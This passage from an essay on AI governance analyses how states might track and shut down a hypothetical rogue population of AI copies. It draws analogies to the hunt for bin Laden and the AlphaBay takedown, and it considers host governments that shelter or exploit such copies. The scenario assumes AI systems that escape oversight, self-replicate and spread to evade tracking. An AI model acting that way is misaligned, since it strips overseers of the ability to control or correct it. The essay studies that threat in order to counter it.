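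Displacement could also help if it made the remaining copies easier to find, for example by crowding them into a few known data centers. Copies that scattered onto household devices would be harder to track. Even good tracking would achieve little unless governments had agreed how to act on it, as the CIA's years of reports on bin Laden's movements in Afghanistan showed.

A closure might also give governments time, but perhaps only a few weeks. The United States had almost two years before al-Qaeda recovered and made little use of that time. If the AI population were growing fast, governments would have to prepare before the closure, just as the Dutch police already controlled the drug market Hansa when AlphaBay's customers arrived. The players in RAND's exercise also wanted a detailed response plan before any crisis.

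Displacing a rogue AI population would do harm if the new host government were harder to pressure, as the Taliban were. Barnett thinks diplomacy, economic pressure or the threat of force might deal with a few uncooperative states, but that control could become infeasible if such states had enough untracked chips.

A host that used the AI population would be worse still. The Taliban protected bin Laden partly because he gave them money and fighters, and an AI population could offer a government research, software or cyberattacks. Barnett expects strong incentives to develop dangerous models despite the risks, and thinks some states might stockpile chips ahead of a ban. If the host government controlled the copies, they would no longer be a rogue population, and the pursuing states would face a national AI program. That might be more dangerous, but they could at least bargain with the government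 running it. The government might also wrongly believe it controlled the copies.

The objection that displacement just moves a threat to a new haven is weaker for software than it was for bin Laden. He could be in only one country at a time, so leaving him in Sudan had some value because it kept him out of Afghanistan. Leaving AI copies alone in one country would not keep them out of the next, and would give them a larger base from which to spread. Closing the first haven would create a new one only if it led another government to protect copies that it would otherwise have ignored or shut down. Closing it would therefore usually be better than leaving it open. The main exception would be a country whose government could watch the copies closely and use them to trace others, where a short delay might be worth the risk.
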